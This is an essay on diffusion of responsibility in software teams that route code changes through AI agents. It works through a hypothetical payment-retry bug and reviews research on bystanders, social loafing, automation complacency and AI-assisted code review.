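# Diffusion of responsibility in software teams that route changes through AI agents

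## How a change reaches production and who answers for it

Diffusion of responsibility is a fall in each person's sense of duty to act because others could act too. Psychologists know it best from emergencies with several bystanders, but it can arise wherever people share a duty, as software teams often do. One engineer writes a change, another checks it, and a third responds if it breaks something. Many teams now hand part of this work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a software task over many steps, such as writing a change and submitting it. Because an agent might also catch a mistake, the people around it may try less hard to catch it themselves. Judging whether this happens requires knowing who was supposed to catch which mistakes.

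### From request to production

A change starts with a request, such as a customer's bug report or a manager's request for a new feature. The engineer who takes on the task becomes the change's author and writes the code in a private copy of the shared code, where unfinished work can't harm anyone. When the code seems ready, the author opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code that colleagues review before anyone merges it. They see it as a "diff", a display of the lines added and removed.

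Automated tests run next. These are small programs that feed the code known inputs and compare the results with the right answers, so they catch only the kinds of failure somebody thought to test for. A reviewer reads the diff, asks questions and requests corrections. Eventually someone gives approval, the recorded act that lets the team merge a pull request, whether or not the approver understood the change. The reviewer and the approver are often the same person, but it is easier to separate the two roles once agents do some of the reading. An independent reviewer is a person who reviews a change they neither wrote nor asked an agent to write.

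Teams can enforce some review rules through the platform that hosts their code. On GitHub, for example, they can block a merge until a certain number of people have approved it. They can also require approval from the code owner, the person or team whose job is to understand, maintain and answer for that part of the code.

Merging adds the change to the shared code. Deployment then puts the new version into production, the machines that serve customers, where it may stay in operation for years. During each shift, one on-call engineer must respond when a running system fails. The failure may come from code that the on-call engineer has never seen, and the code's author may have moved to another team.

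Agents add one more role, the invoker, meaning the person who asked an agent to make a change. As with an author, the change would not exist without the invoker, but the invoker can submit it without having read a line of it.

### Four ways to route a change through agents

In the most familiar arrangement an agent writes the code and a person reviews it. This looks like ordinary review with a faster author, but Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out a difference. A human author has reasons for each choice and can defend them when a reviewer asks. An agent also works through reasons, but the tools usually discard them once the diff exists, so the reviewer has to reconstruct what the change was for. Osmani quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". (Whether that is literally true depends on the invoker, who may have read it carefully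 before submitting it.)

An agent can also review changes that a person has written. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes an automated reviewer, built on the company's model Claude, that reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic tested it retrospectively and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. The company's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third is a clear gain if people keep reading as carefully as before. If they read less carefully because the agent has already looked, some of that gain disappears, and the agent would still have missed the other two thirds.

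In many teams, agents write and review the code, and a person approves it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 14% said their organisations have clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. We can't tell from the 47% figure how many of these teams also have a person read the diff.

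Finally, an agent can also approve a change. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) studied the documentation of four coding tools: GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Two require a person to act at the point of merging, and one only gives advice. Cursor's documentation describes an agent that approves a change itself if the change falls below a risk threshold, which a person set once in advance. Bots have opened pull requests and commented on them for about a decade, so Farrag and Saber see the new element as fairly narrow: an agent, instead of a person, forms the judgement and issues the approval.

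One team at OpenAI seems to have gone further. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes five months of building a product with no manually written code, under the motto "Humans steer. Agents execute." According to *Zero Human-Written Code*, a summary of the project by the software vendor ZenML, the team also ruled out human code review. People on such a team still decide what to build, but nobody has to look at any particular change.

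### How much of the code AI writes

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Favaro and Clark put Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges at more than 80% as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure covers lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code.

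Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026) reports that 75% of all new code at the company was "AI-generated and approved by engineers" in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. It does not define "AI-generated", so a line that an engineer accepted from autocomplete may count the same as one from an agent that worked alone for hours.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference in spring 2026 that AI writes roughly 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). He added that it is hard to know what percentage AI is *not* writing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how long the company's agents run rather than their share of the code. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, while people still set the priorities and judged which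 results to pursue.

These numbers measure somewhat different things, so ranking the three companies by them would mean little. They are also several months old, and all three are probably higher as of December 2026, given how fast Google's share was rising.

The percentages do show that agents now normally both write and review code. If Claude writes most of Anthropic's merged code and also reads proposed changes before they merge, then most code there must pass through an agent twice. The same is true at OpenAI, where Romain Huet said in December 2025 that Codex, the company's coding agent, reviews every internal pull request. The percentages don't show how closely any person reads the result, but human reviewers certainly have more to read. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic calls human review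 a new bottleneck.

### The retry change

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen work on the team that owns a payment service, which charges customers' cards by sending requests to a bank. Requests sometimes fail, and the customer sees an error. Ana asks an agent to make the service retry failed requests.

Making a payment service retry failed requests is a small job, but it has a well-known risk of charging customers twice. If a request never reached the bank, sending it again is harmless. But if the bank charged the card and the network lost the reply, a retry charges the customer again. The payment service can't tell these cases apart because it receives no reply in either one. The standard safeguard is to give each payment a unique label, so the bank can recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

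The agent leaves out the guard. Ana's request didn't mention it, although an experienced payments engineer would have added it without being told. The agent also writes tests, which pass because they cover only requests that never arrived. An AI reviewer reads the pull request and raises no objections. Ben, the independent reviewer, sees a short, tidy diff, passing tests and no objections from the AI reviewer. He approves the change, and it goes into production that afternoon.

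The change works well for two weeks, and fewer customers see errors. Then one night the connection to the bank becomes unreliable and replies start to go missing. An alert wakes Chen, the on-call engineer, who finds that customers are paying twice and has never seen the code causing it.

### Who was responsible?

The question has at least four meanings, and in this case they lead to different answers.

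It can be a question about causes. The agent wrote the faulty code, so it is the nearest cause, in the same sense that a faulty valve causes a flood. It isn't the only cause, because a more careful request from Ana would have prevented the double charges, and so would a better test or a refusal from Ben. Finding one such cause doesn't rule out the others, so identifying them helps in working out what to fix but helps much less in deciding who should have done better.

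That question is about who had a duty to make sure the change was safe. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) hold that whoever directed the work and accepted its results answers for all of it, however much of it AI performed. Their rule is for AI research, but it carries over easily to other software. By that rule, the duty was primarily Ana's. Many teams would say it was Ben's, since an independent reviewer is there to catch such problems. Both views can be right, but a duty shared by two people is vulnerable to diffusion of responsibility. Ana can count on Ben to look, Ben can assume Ana already has, and both can rely on the AI reviewer. Chen also had a duty, but it began only when the alert went off.

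Accountability is a narrower idea. Farrag and Saber note that writing on governance usually takes its definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Under that definition, an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can question them and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In a software company the forum might be a manager, or the meeting a team holds after a failure. Ben would probably have the most to explain there, because his name is on the approval. Chen can describe what happened that night but can't justify a decision other people made.

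The agent fits this definition badly. Osmani lists accountability among the things that stay with people, "because you cannot page a model at 3am". Taken literally, that reason is out of date. Anthropic describes an incident in which an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. After an engineer pointed Claude at the problem, it traced the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. But investigating a failure is different from answering for it. An agent can explain the retry change on request, and the meeting can judge that explanation poor, but it is hard to see what consequence the agent could then face.

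Legal liability most likely falls on the company that employs all three engineers. The customers paid that company and will want their money back from it. The agent vendor's terms will usually prevent the company from passing the cost on to the vendor. Farrag and Saber build on an earlier study by Treude, who read the terms of nine AI coding tools and found that providers make the user responsible for the correctness of the output, no matter how independently the tool produced it. The "user" is the customer bound by the contract, normally the employer when the tool is used at work. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, even though Cursor also documents a product that does this evaluation and records an approval. Such terms cover only the relationship between provider and customer, and other law may limit them or give the people who paid twice claims of their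 own.

The story doesn't establish that Ben read less carefully because an AI reviewer had gone first. Good engineers sometimes miss flaws, and he might have missed this one with no agent involved and an hour to spare. Finding out would require comparing people who work with an agent to people who work without one, and the available data are mixed. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms and finds that reviews take longer and involve more comments after firms adopt agents. Bodkin and colleagues found that in open-source AI projects, human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines roughly halved between early 2024 and mid-2026. These findings can both be true if changes have grown faster than the discussion of them. Neither measures care directly, since reviewers may also comment more because the code is worse. We still don't know whether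 adding an agent makes people take less care over a change, or whether a team can set up the arrangement so that they take more.

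## What diffusion of responsibility is

Psychologists began to study diffusion of responsibility after Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York in 1964. The *New York Times* reported that 38 people watched the attack from their homes and none called the police. Later researchers have questioned that account, but at the time many commentators took it as proof that city life makes people callous. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, proposed instead that no witness felt personally responsible for calling because each could see that others were watching too.

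### The seizure experiment

To test this idea, Darley and Latané invited students at New York University to discuss the personal problems of college life over an intercom. Each student sat alone in a small room, supposedly to protect everyone's anonymity. The other members of the group were recordings, though the student didn't know it. One of them mentioned while introducing himself that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

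The more people students thought could hear the seizure, the less likely they were to report it. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported it before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four. The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 students), but chance alone would rarely produce differences this large. The gap narrowed with time, but 38% of those who thought four others were listening never reported the seizure, while everyone who thought they were the only listener eventually did.

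Darley and Latané thought that the pressure to act falls entirely on a lone witness but is shared when several people could act, as is any blame for doing nothing. A witness who can't see the others may also assume that one of them is already dealing with the problem.

The students who stayed in their rooms weren't indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. They said they had known about the other listeners but that this hadn't affected what they did. The comparison between groups shows that it had, so people can evidently be affected without noticing.

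In one version of the experiment, the other listener said he was a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital's emergency wards. The real students reported the seizure just as readily as they did when the other listener claimed no medical experience. Only five students heard this version, so it is weak evidence. Darley and Latané also point out that fetching help takes no medical training. Spotting a missing guard against double charging does take skill, so a reviewer might defer to an expert colleague more than these students did.

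### Social loafing

Code review is more like the tasks in research on social loafing than like reporting the seizure. Reading a diff takes sustained effort, and a reviewer can put in a lot or almost none, whereas a person either walks down a corridor to report a seizure or doesn't. Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone.

The earliest evidence came from rope pulling. Ringelmann found that one person could pull with an average force of 63 kg, while eight people together managed 248 kg, about half of what eight separate pulls would add up to. But people pulling together also lose force because they pull at slightly different moments, so the shortfall doesn't show that anyone tried less hard.

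Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, separated the two causes by asking students to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of other people shouting. On some trials, a student believed that others were shouting too but was really shouting alone. Nobody could get in the student's way on those trials, so any drop in volume had to come from reduced effort. When students believed they were shouting with one other person, they reached 82% of the intensity they reached when they knew they were alone, and when they believed they were shouting with five others, they reached 74%.

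Shouting is a long way from reviewing code. Latané and colleagues also mention an experiment on a more similar task, in which people judged poems and editorials. Participants reported less mental effort when they belonged to a group of unidentifiable judges than when they alone were responsible for the judgement. (This relies on people's own accounts of their effort, which may be no more reliable than those of the students in the seizure experiment.)

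In a 1993 meta-analysis of 78 studies, Karau and Williams found social loafing across many kinds of task and group, but its size depended heavily on the circumstances.

People loaf less when others can see what each person contributed. Latané and colleagues explain that when n people share the reward for their total output equally, each gets back only 1/n of what their extra effort adds. Members of larger groups therefore have less reason to try, unless someone can trace the effort to the person who made it. Code review only partly meets this condition. The platform shows everyone that Ben approved the retry change, but it usually doesn't record whether he studied the diff for twenty minutes or glanced at it for twenty seconds, and nobody will have a reason to ask unless the change fails.

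People also loaf less when the task matters to them. That should help with a payment service, where mistakes cost customers money. But the reviewer has to notice that a particular change is risky, and Ben was looking at a short, tidy diff for a feature that sounded routine.

Low expectations of others can even reverse the effect. In *Social loafing and social compensation* (Williams and Karau, 1991), participants generated ideas either jointly or for individual scores. Those who expected their partner to do badly worked harder when the work was joint, apparently to make up for the partner. This "social compensation" disappeared when the task seemed unimportant.

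If people respond to AI reviewers as they do to human partners, Ben would read more closely after a reviewer with a poor reputation than after one with a good one. Improving the tool could then make people less careful, which might cancel some of the improvement. It isn't clear that people treat a machine as a partner in this sense. Research on automation complacency, which means checking an automated system too little because it usually works, addresses that question more directly.

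### How strong the effect is

The bystander effect has held up fairly well, though it is moderate on average. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous and when the bystanders knew each other.

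In an earlier experiment by Fischer and others, reported in The Psychologist, the presence of other people discouraged helping much less when the danger was greater. Participants witnessed a man becoming violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of the participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, which spurs them to help.

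It is unclear from these findings how strong the effect would be in a software team. Ana, Ben and Chen know each other, which should make it weaker, but a faulty diff doesn't look like an emergency, which should make it stronger. When Ben approved the retry change, no customer was in visible trouble and nothing on his screen suggested danger. The danger became obvious two weeks later, when the alert went to one person.

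### When each person does less but somebody still acts

If each person in a larger group is less willing to act, the victim isn't necessarily worse off, because the group also contains more people who might help. If each of n people acts independently with probability p, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Darley and Latané used this formula to work out how groups of real listeners would have done. In their figures for the moment when the victim's voice cut out, individual helping fell by almost two thirds between one listener and five. With those figures, the formula gives the victim an 85% chance of getting help with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five.

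But help would have come later. By 45 seconds into the seizure, about half of the lone listeners had helped, while no one in a group of five would have helped yet.

Outside the laboratory, victims usually get help. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues) examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of an intervention by about 10%. Most bystanders still did nothing; on average, about 16 were present and fewer than four intervened.

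Philpot and colleagues didn't test whether each bystander would have been more likely to step in if no one else had been there, so their results don't contradict the seizure experiment. They also counted fairly small acts, such as a calming gesture, as stepping in, and their footage came from city centres with many bars and restaurants. Still, the study is a good reason not to conclude from the bystander effect that a crowd is useless.

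The same arithmetic applies to review. Suppose Ben, working alone, would catch 60% of serious flaws, and the team adds an AI reviewer that catches a third of them. If Ben's own rate stays at 60%, the two together catch about 73%. If he relaxes and catches only 50%, they catch about 67%, which is still more than Ben would catch alone. His rate would have to fall below 40% before the two together caught fewer flaws than he would have caught alone. So a team could have diffusion of responsibility and still ship fewer bugs.

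This assumes that Ben and the AI reviewer miss flaws independently, which is optimistic. Both might look closely at the lines in the diff without considering what has been left out. They would then both tend to overlook a missing guard, and the second check would add much less than the formula implies.

### The volunteer's dilemma

People may also leave a job to others without feeling any less responsible. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which a group gets something all its members want as long as one of them makes a sacrifice for it. Everyone would prefer somebody else to make the sacrifice, but if nobody does, everyone loses.

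Suppose each of N people gains b if at least one person acts, and anyone who acts loses c, which is less than b. A person alone will always act, because b − c is greater than zero. With two or more people, the choice depends on what the others do. Let q be the probability that any one person does nothing. Acting always gives b − c. Doing nothing gives b if at least one of the other N − 1 people acts, which has probability 1 − q^(N−1).

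If acting paid better than doing nothing, everyone would act, and then each person would do better by leaving it to the others. If doing nothing paid better, nobody would act, and then each person would do better by stepping in. When everyone behaves in the same way, the only stable point is where the two options pay equally:

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

This simplifies to q^(N−1) = c/b, so each person does nothing with probability q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N people do nothing is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). For c/b = 0.25, the results are as follows.

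| People who could act | Chance that a given person does nothing | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% |
| 5 | 71% | 18% |
| 10 | 86% | 21% |

In this model, adding people hurts everyone who depends on the result. Each person becomes less willing to act, and the larger number of people doesn't make up for it, so the chance that nobody acts rises towards 25% as the group grows. Bergstrom (2012) showed in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* that this chance also rises with group size when several people may volunteer but only one has to do the work.

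Real groups seem to do better than the model predicts. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade (2020) ran a version of the game with 80 participants in Copenhagen. A "victim" started with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander gave up 4 points to stop the loss. Of bystanders who were alone, 60.7% helped immediately, compared with 17.9% in groups of two and 11.1% in groups of four. Bystanders in larger groups were also somewhat less likely to help at all, as the model predicts. But the share of victims who got help rose from 75% with one bystander to 92.9% with two and 98.2% with four, whereas the model predicts a fall.

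The likely reason is that people differ, whereas in the model everyone is alike. About 30% of the participants never helped, however many others there were. If 30% of people never help, there is a 30% chance that a lone bystander won't, but less than a 1% chance that four bystanders picked at random are all people who never help. A larger group is useful mainly because it is more likely to include someone who cares enough to act.

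Campos-Mercade concludes that people were free-riding rather than losing their sense of responsibility. Someone who no longer felt responsible would refuse to help, but most of these bystanders were still willing and waited to see whether someone else would pay first. Strictly speaking, free-riding isn't diffusion of responsibility. But the two are hard to tell apart in practice, and a team may have little need to do so, since in both cases Ben reads less because somebody else could do the reading.

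Ben's own calculation is easier to follow if we treat the AI reviewer as a check of known reliability rather than as another player who might shirk. If the effort of reading the diff properly is a quarter of what a proper check is worth to him, he is better off leaving it to others only if he thinks there is more than a 75% chance that they will do the job. An AI reviewer that catches a third of serious flaws falls far short of that on its own. But if Ben also thinks there is more than about a 63% chance that Ana would have caught any flaw herself, the combined chance exceeds 75%. Both estimates could seem reasonable and still be wrong.

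### Three related ideas

Pluralistic ignorance also makes people in groups slow to act, but it does so by changing what they believe about the situation. People in a room filling with smoke may each suspect a fire, see the others sitting calmly and conclude that there isn't one. They do nothing because they think nothing needs doing, not because they have left the duty to someone else. Darley and Latané ruled out pluralistic ignorance in the seizure experiment by making sure that no student could tell how the others were reacting.

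Something similar may have happened to Ben. He saw that the AI reviewer had raised no objections and may have taken that as a sign that the change was safe. This is sensible up to a point. Suppose that one in ten changes like this one has a serious flaw, and that the AI reviewer flags a third of these flaws and never raises a false alarm. When it flags nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 10% to about 7%. That would justify slightly less worry, but hardly skipping the diff.

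The problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980, concerns judgements after the event. Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. This difficulty can arise when everyone involved has worked as hard as they could. Responsibility can also diffuse without it. If Ben's company had a clear rule that the approver answers for every change, the people at the meeting after the failure would know whom to ask, but Ben might still have skimmed the diff because the AI reviewer had gone first.

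The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004, in an argument about learning machines. We normally hold people responsible only for things they could foresee and control to some degree. If a machine learns from its own experience, its makers and users may be unable to predict or control what it does, so it may be unfair to blame any of them. This differs from the problem of many hands, in which there are too many plausible candidates for blame rather than none.

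The retry change doesn't seem to involve this kind of gap. Ana couldn't have predicted exactly what the agent would write, but she and Ben could both read it before it went into production, and the missing guard was a well-known risk.

### The absence test

We can tell diffusion of responsibility from an ordinary mistake by asking whether the same person would have taken more care if the others had been absent. Darley and Latané tested this with groups of students by keeping the emergency the same and changing only the number of other listeners. For a single person, we have to imagine the same diff and deadline with nobody else to catch the flaw.

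Ben's mistake could have several explanations, and the test gives different results for them. Perhaps he had never worked on payments and didn't know that a retry could charge a customer twice. He might then have read every line carefully and still approved the change, with or without an AI reviewer. Or perhaps he had a dozen other pull requests waiting and would have skimmed this one anyway. That would be overload, and removing the AI reviewer would only have given him more work. But if he would have read the diff closely without an AI reviewer, its presence reduced his care.

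Even then, there are two possible reasons. Ben may have felt that the job was no longer entirely his, or he may have treated the AI reviewer's silence as evidence that the code was sound. To tell which, suppose the AI reviewer still checks the change but Ben can't see its comments until he has submitted his own. If he still skims the diff, he is relying on the fact that someone else is checking, but if he reads it closely, he had been relying on the result of that check. Likewise, the students in the seizure experiment knew that others were listening but not what those others were doing.

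It also matters which of the others we imagine absent. Ben may have trusted the AI reviewer very little and assumed that Ana had checked the agent's work line by line. If so, telling him that she hadn't might make him read the change more carefully than switching off the AI reviewer would. He might even have relied on Chen being on call if a problem got through review.

Nobody can rerun that afternoon, and Ben's own account won't settle whether the AI reviewer affected him, given how confidently the students in the seizure experiment said that the other listeners had made no difference. A team could switch the AI reviewer on for a random half of its pull requests, plant a few known flaws in both halves, and compare how many of those flaws people find on their own. That would show the average effect on the team's reviewers, but not why Ben missed this flaw.

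The test applies to Ana as well. She submitted the agent's code knowing that an AI reviewer and a colleague would both see it before it reached customers. If she would have checked it more carefully without them, then the review process made her less careful. That could have happened on any team with code review, even before agents wrote code.

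## Sharing a task with a machine

Nearly all the research on bystanders and social loafing concerns people who share a task with other people. To conclude from it that AI reviewers make code review worse, we need three premises:

- People ease off when a competent partner shares their task.
- People treat an agent as such a partner.
- The agent doesn't make up for what they stop doing.

The argument fails if people regard an agent as a tool and stay careful, or if they relax but the agent catches more flaws than they let through.

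### Easing off behind a good partner

Whether people ease off seems to depend on how good their partner is. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

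People seem to loaf only when they believe the other checker does the job well. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, which reports experiments on human inspectors, cites earlier studies that found no loafing when the partner was only moderately reliable. It also cites Williams and Karau's finding that a poor partner could even make people work harder.

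### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Cymek and colleagues replaced the first inspector with a robot. They asked 42 students to find scratches, cracked components and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Some students worked alone, while the others received boards that a robotic arm had supposedly inspected already, with red marks around the defects. The arm only simulated the inspection. Each image stayed blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board the student looked at and for how long.

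For the first three quarters of the session, the red marks showed every defect. In the last quarter they left out five. Students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while students who followed the robot found 3.3.

Yet the two groups seemed to work equally hard. Both looked at around 90% of each board, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per image to about 11. Both reported putting in a lot of effort and feeling responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. If Ben did the same, a log showing that he had scrolled through the whole diff would be weak evidence that he had paid attention to it.

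This one result is weak evidence. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The comparison of effort also leaves out the last quarter of the session, when the robot missed defects. In an earlier experiment, people who filled gift bags alongside a robot did as well as they did alone.

Even if the difference is real, it could have two explanations. The students may have felt that the job was partly the robot's, which would be diffusion of responsibility, although they didn't report feeling less responsible. Or they may have learned from an hour of perfect marks that an unmarked board was probably fine.

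### Automation complacency

Learning to rely on the marks would be automation complacency. It differs from diffusion of responsibility because it requires only a machine that is usually right, not a group. An engineer who works alone can become complacent about a set of tests that has never let a bug through, without thinking that anyone else shares the duty.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that comes close to isolating complacency. Eighty students did a simulated flying task in which they followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response. The aid couldn't press the buttons, so the students always had to respond themselves.

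The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these six, while students without it missed 0.2. Skitka had told the students with the aid that it was fallible, and on average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They relied on it anyway, and they reported as much effort as the students who had no aid.

The aid recommended the wrong action in another six events. The students knew that their gauges and map were always accurate, but on average they followed the aid in 3.9 of the six.

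Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it. But they made a cluster of errors in the few cases where the aid was silent or wrong. For a payment service, this trade-off would be worthwhile only if the flaws the machine misses are no more harmful than the ones it catches.

In a 2010 review of research on complacency, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, affects experts as well as novices, and can't be overcome by practice alone. A reviewer with a dozen pull requests waiting is in much the same position as a student handling a joystick and four gauges at once.

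The distinction matters when a team chooses a remedy. The company could announce that Ben alone answers for the retry change, which should reduce any diffusion of responsibility. He might still be complacent, since Skitka's students missed events even though no one else could press the buttons.

### Whether people treat agents as partners

Cymek and colleagues chose a robot with a physical body because people tend to see such machines as social partners. They left it to others to test whether people loaf alongside AI that has no body. An AI reviewer usually appears only as a name next to comments, so it may feel less like a colleague.

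Whether the agent wrote the code or reviewed it also matters. People have new code to check when an agent writes it, but an agent's review gives them a reason to check less. Most of the evidence that people stay alert concerns agents that write code.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review four short files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which passages each participant saw labelled. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, stayed about the same.

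So the label didn't make these reviewers relax. But people can look for a long time without noticing much, as the circuit board example suggests, and Khojah and colleagues didn't count how many of the planted faults the reviewers found. Their sessions lasted only an hour, too short for anyone to get used to an agent. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), an analysis of 400 repeat reviewers, approval rates for agents' pull requests rose as reviewers gained experience with them.

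Meta found another case in which AI gave reviewers more to do. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials of a tool that turns a reviewer's comment into a suggested fix. Reviewers who could see the fixes spent 5.5% longer looking at the change, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the fixes as well. When Meta collapsed the fixes on reviewers' screens, the slowdown disappeared.

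Neither experiment put people in Ben's position, where a machine had already done his job. The evidence on that situation is less reassuring.

### Starting from an AI-written review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 flaws in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews of them by 29 developers. For a third of the reviews, the developer started from scratch. For another third, the developer started from a review by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and could keep, change or delete its comments. For the rest, the developer started from a review that listed every planted flaw. The researchers had written this review but told the developers it was automatic.

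The GPT-4 reviews identified 42% of the planted flaws on average. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who started from scratch. The first group reported more issues in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor.

If the developers had kept the 42% of flaws that GPT-4 found and then found half of the rest, they would have reached 71%. They finished at 50%, which could mean that they more or less stopped searching, and Tufano and colleagues think the AI review biased them. But if GPT-4 mostly found flaws that people find anyway, the developers could have searched as hard as ever and still got that result. The experiment was also small, and I estimate from its regression results that the GPT-4 review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a given flaw.

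There is better evidence that the AI review led different developers to look in the same places. Developers who started from scratch commented on 484 different lines between them, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's reviews, even though a typical review covered about as many lines in both cases. For one program, three developers working from scratch found eight issues between them in places where only one of the three had commented, while three developers with the GPT-4 review found three. A team that adds a second human reviewer may therefore gain less than it expects if both reviewers start by reading the same AI comments.

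This effect may have little to do with shared duty or trust in machines, because a comment on one line draws attention to that line whoever wrote it. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment with 85 participants in which existing comments on a change helped reviewers find particular kinds of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked.

An AI reviewer that leaves no comments is a different case, because it doesn't direct attention to any part of the code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of surveyed developers said they check whether AI comments on pull requests are valid. This good habit wouldn't have helped Ben, who had no comments to check.

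The AI reviews didn't save time either. Reviews took an average of 42 minutes from scratch, 56 with GPT-4's review and 57 with the complete list of flaws, although these differences could easily be due to chance. The developers still had to read each comment and compare it with the code. Companies have reported mixed results. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 200 engineers at Tata 1mg, where the company's own AI reviewer significantly reduced review time. But an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, cited in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), found that pull requests took longer to close with AI review. A shorter review could mean either that the tool helped or that people took less care.

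GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models catch many more flaws, so the 42% figure is weak evidence about today's AI reviewers. The human behaviour has probably changed less, because people still have limited time and a list of comments is still an easy place to start.

The argument that the agent doesn't make up for what people stop doing weakens as tools improve. Developers who received the complete list usually reported every planted flaw by keeping what was on it. If an AI reviewer caught 90% of serious flaws, Ben could stop reading and the team would still do better than if he worked alone and caught 60%. The argument would then apply mainly to flaws that AI reviewers often overlook, such as a missing guard that nobody mentioned in the request. Those may also be the flaws that agents tend to introduce.

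Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the person has submitted their own comments. Developers in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a study of AI-assisted review, similarly warned about over-reliance, especially when the assistant led the review. The experiment still needs to be repeated with current models and realistic changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still called for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue in people who review AI-written code.

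### Delegation and dishonesty

Unlike Ben, who shared a check, Ana handed over a whole job. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them. Participants saw a series of die rolls in private and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. When they made the reports themselves, 95% were honest.

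Honesty fell when a machine made the reports, and it fell furthest when people could be vague about what they wanted. About 75% of participants were honest when they had to tell the machine which number to report for each roll. About half were honest when they chose example data to train it. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", the figure was about 15%. (The dial had seven settings and only one asked purely for accuracy, so its design may explain some of that drop.)

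Engineers, however, usually instruct agents in ordinary language. In the die-roll experiment with written instructions, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked other people to.

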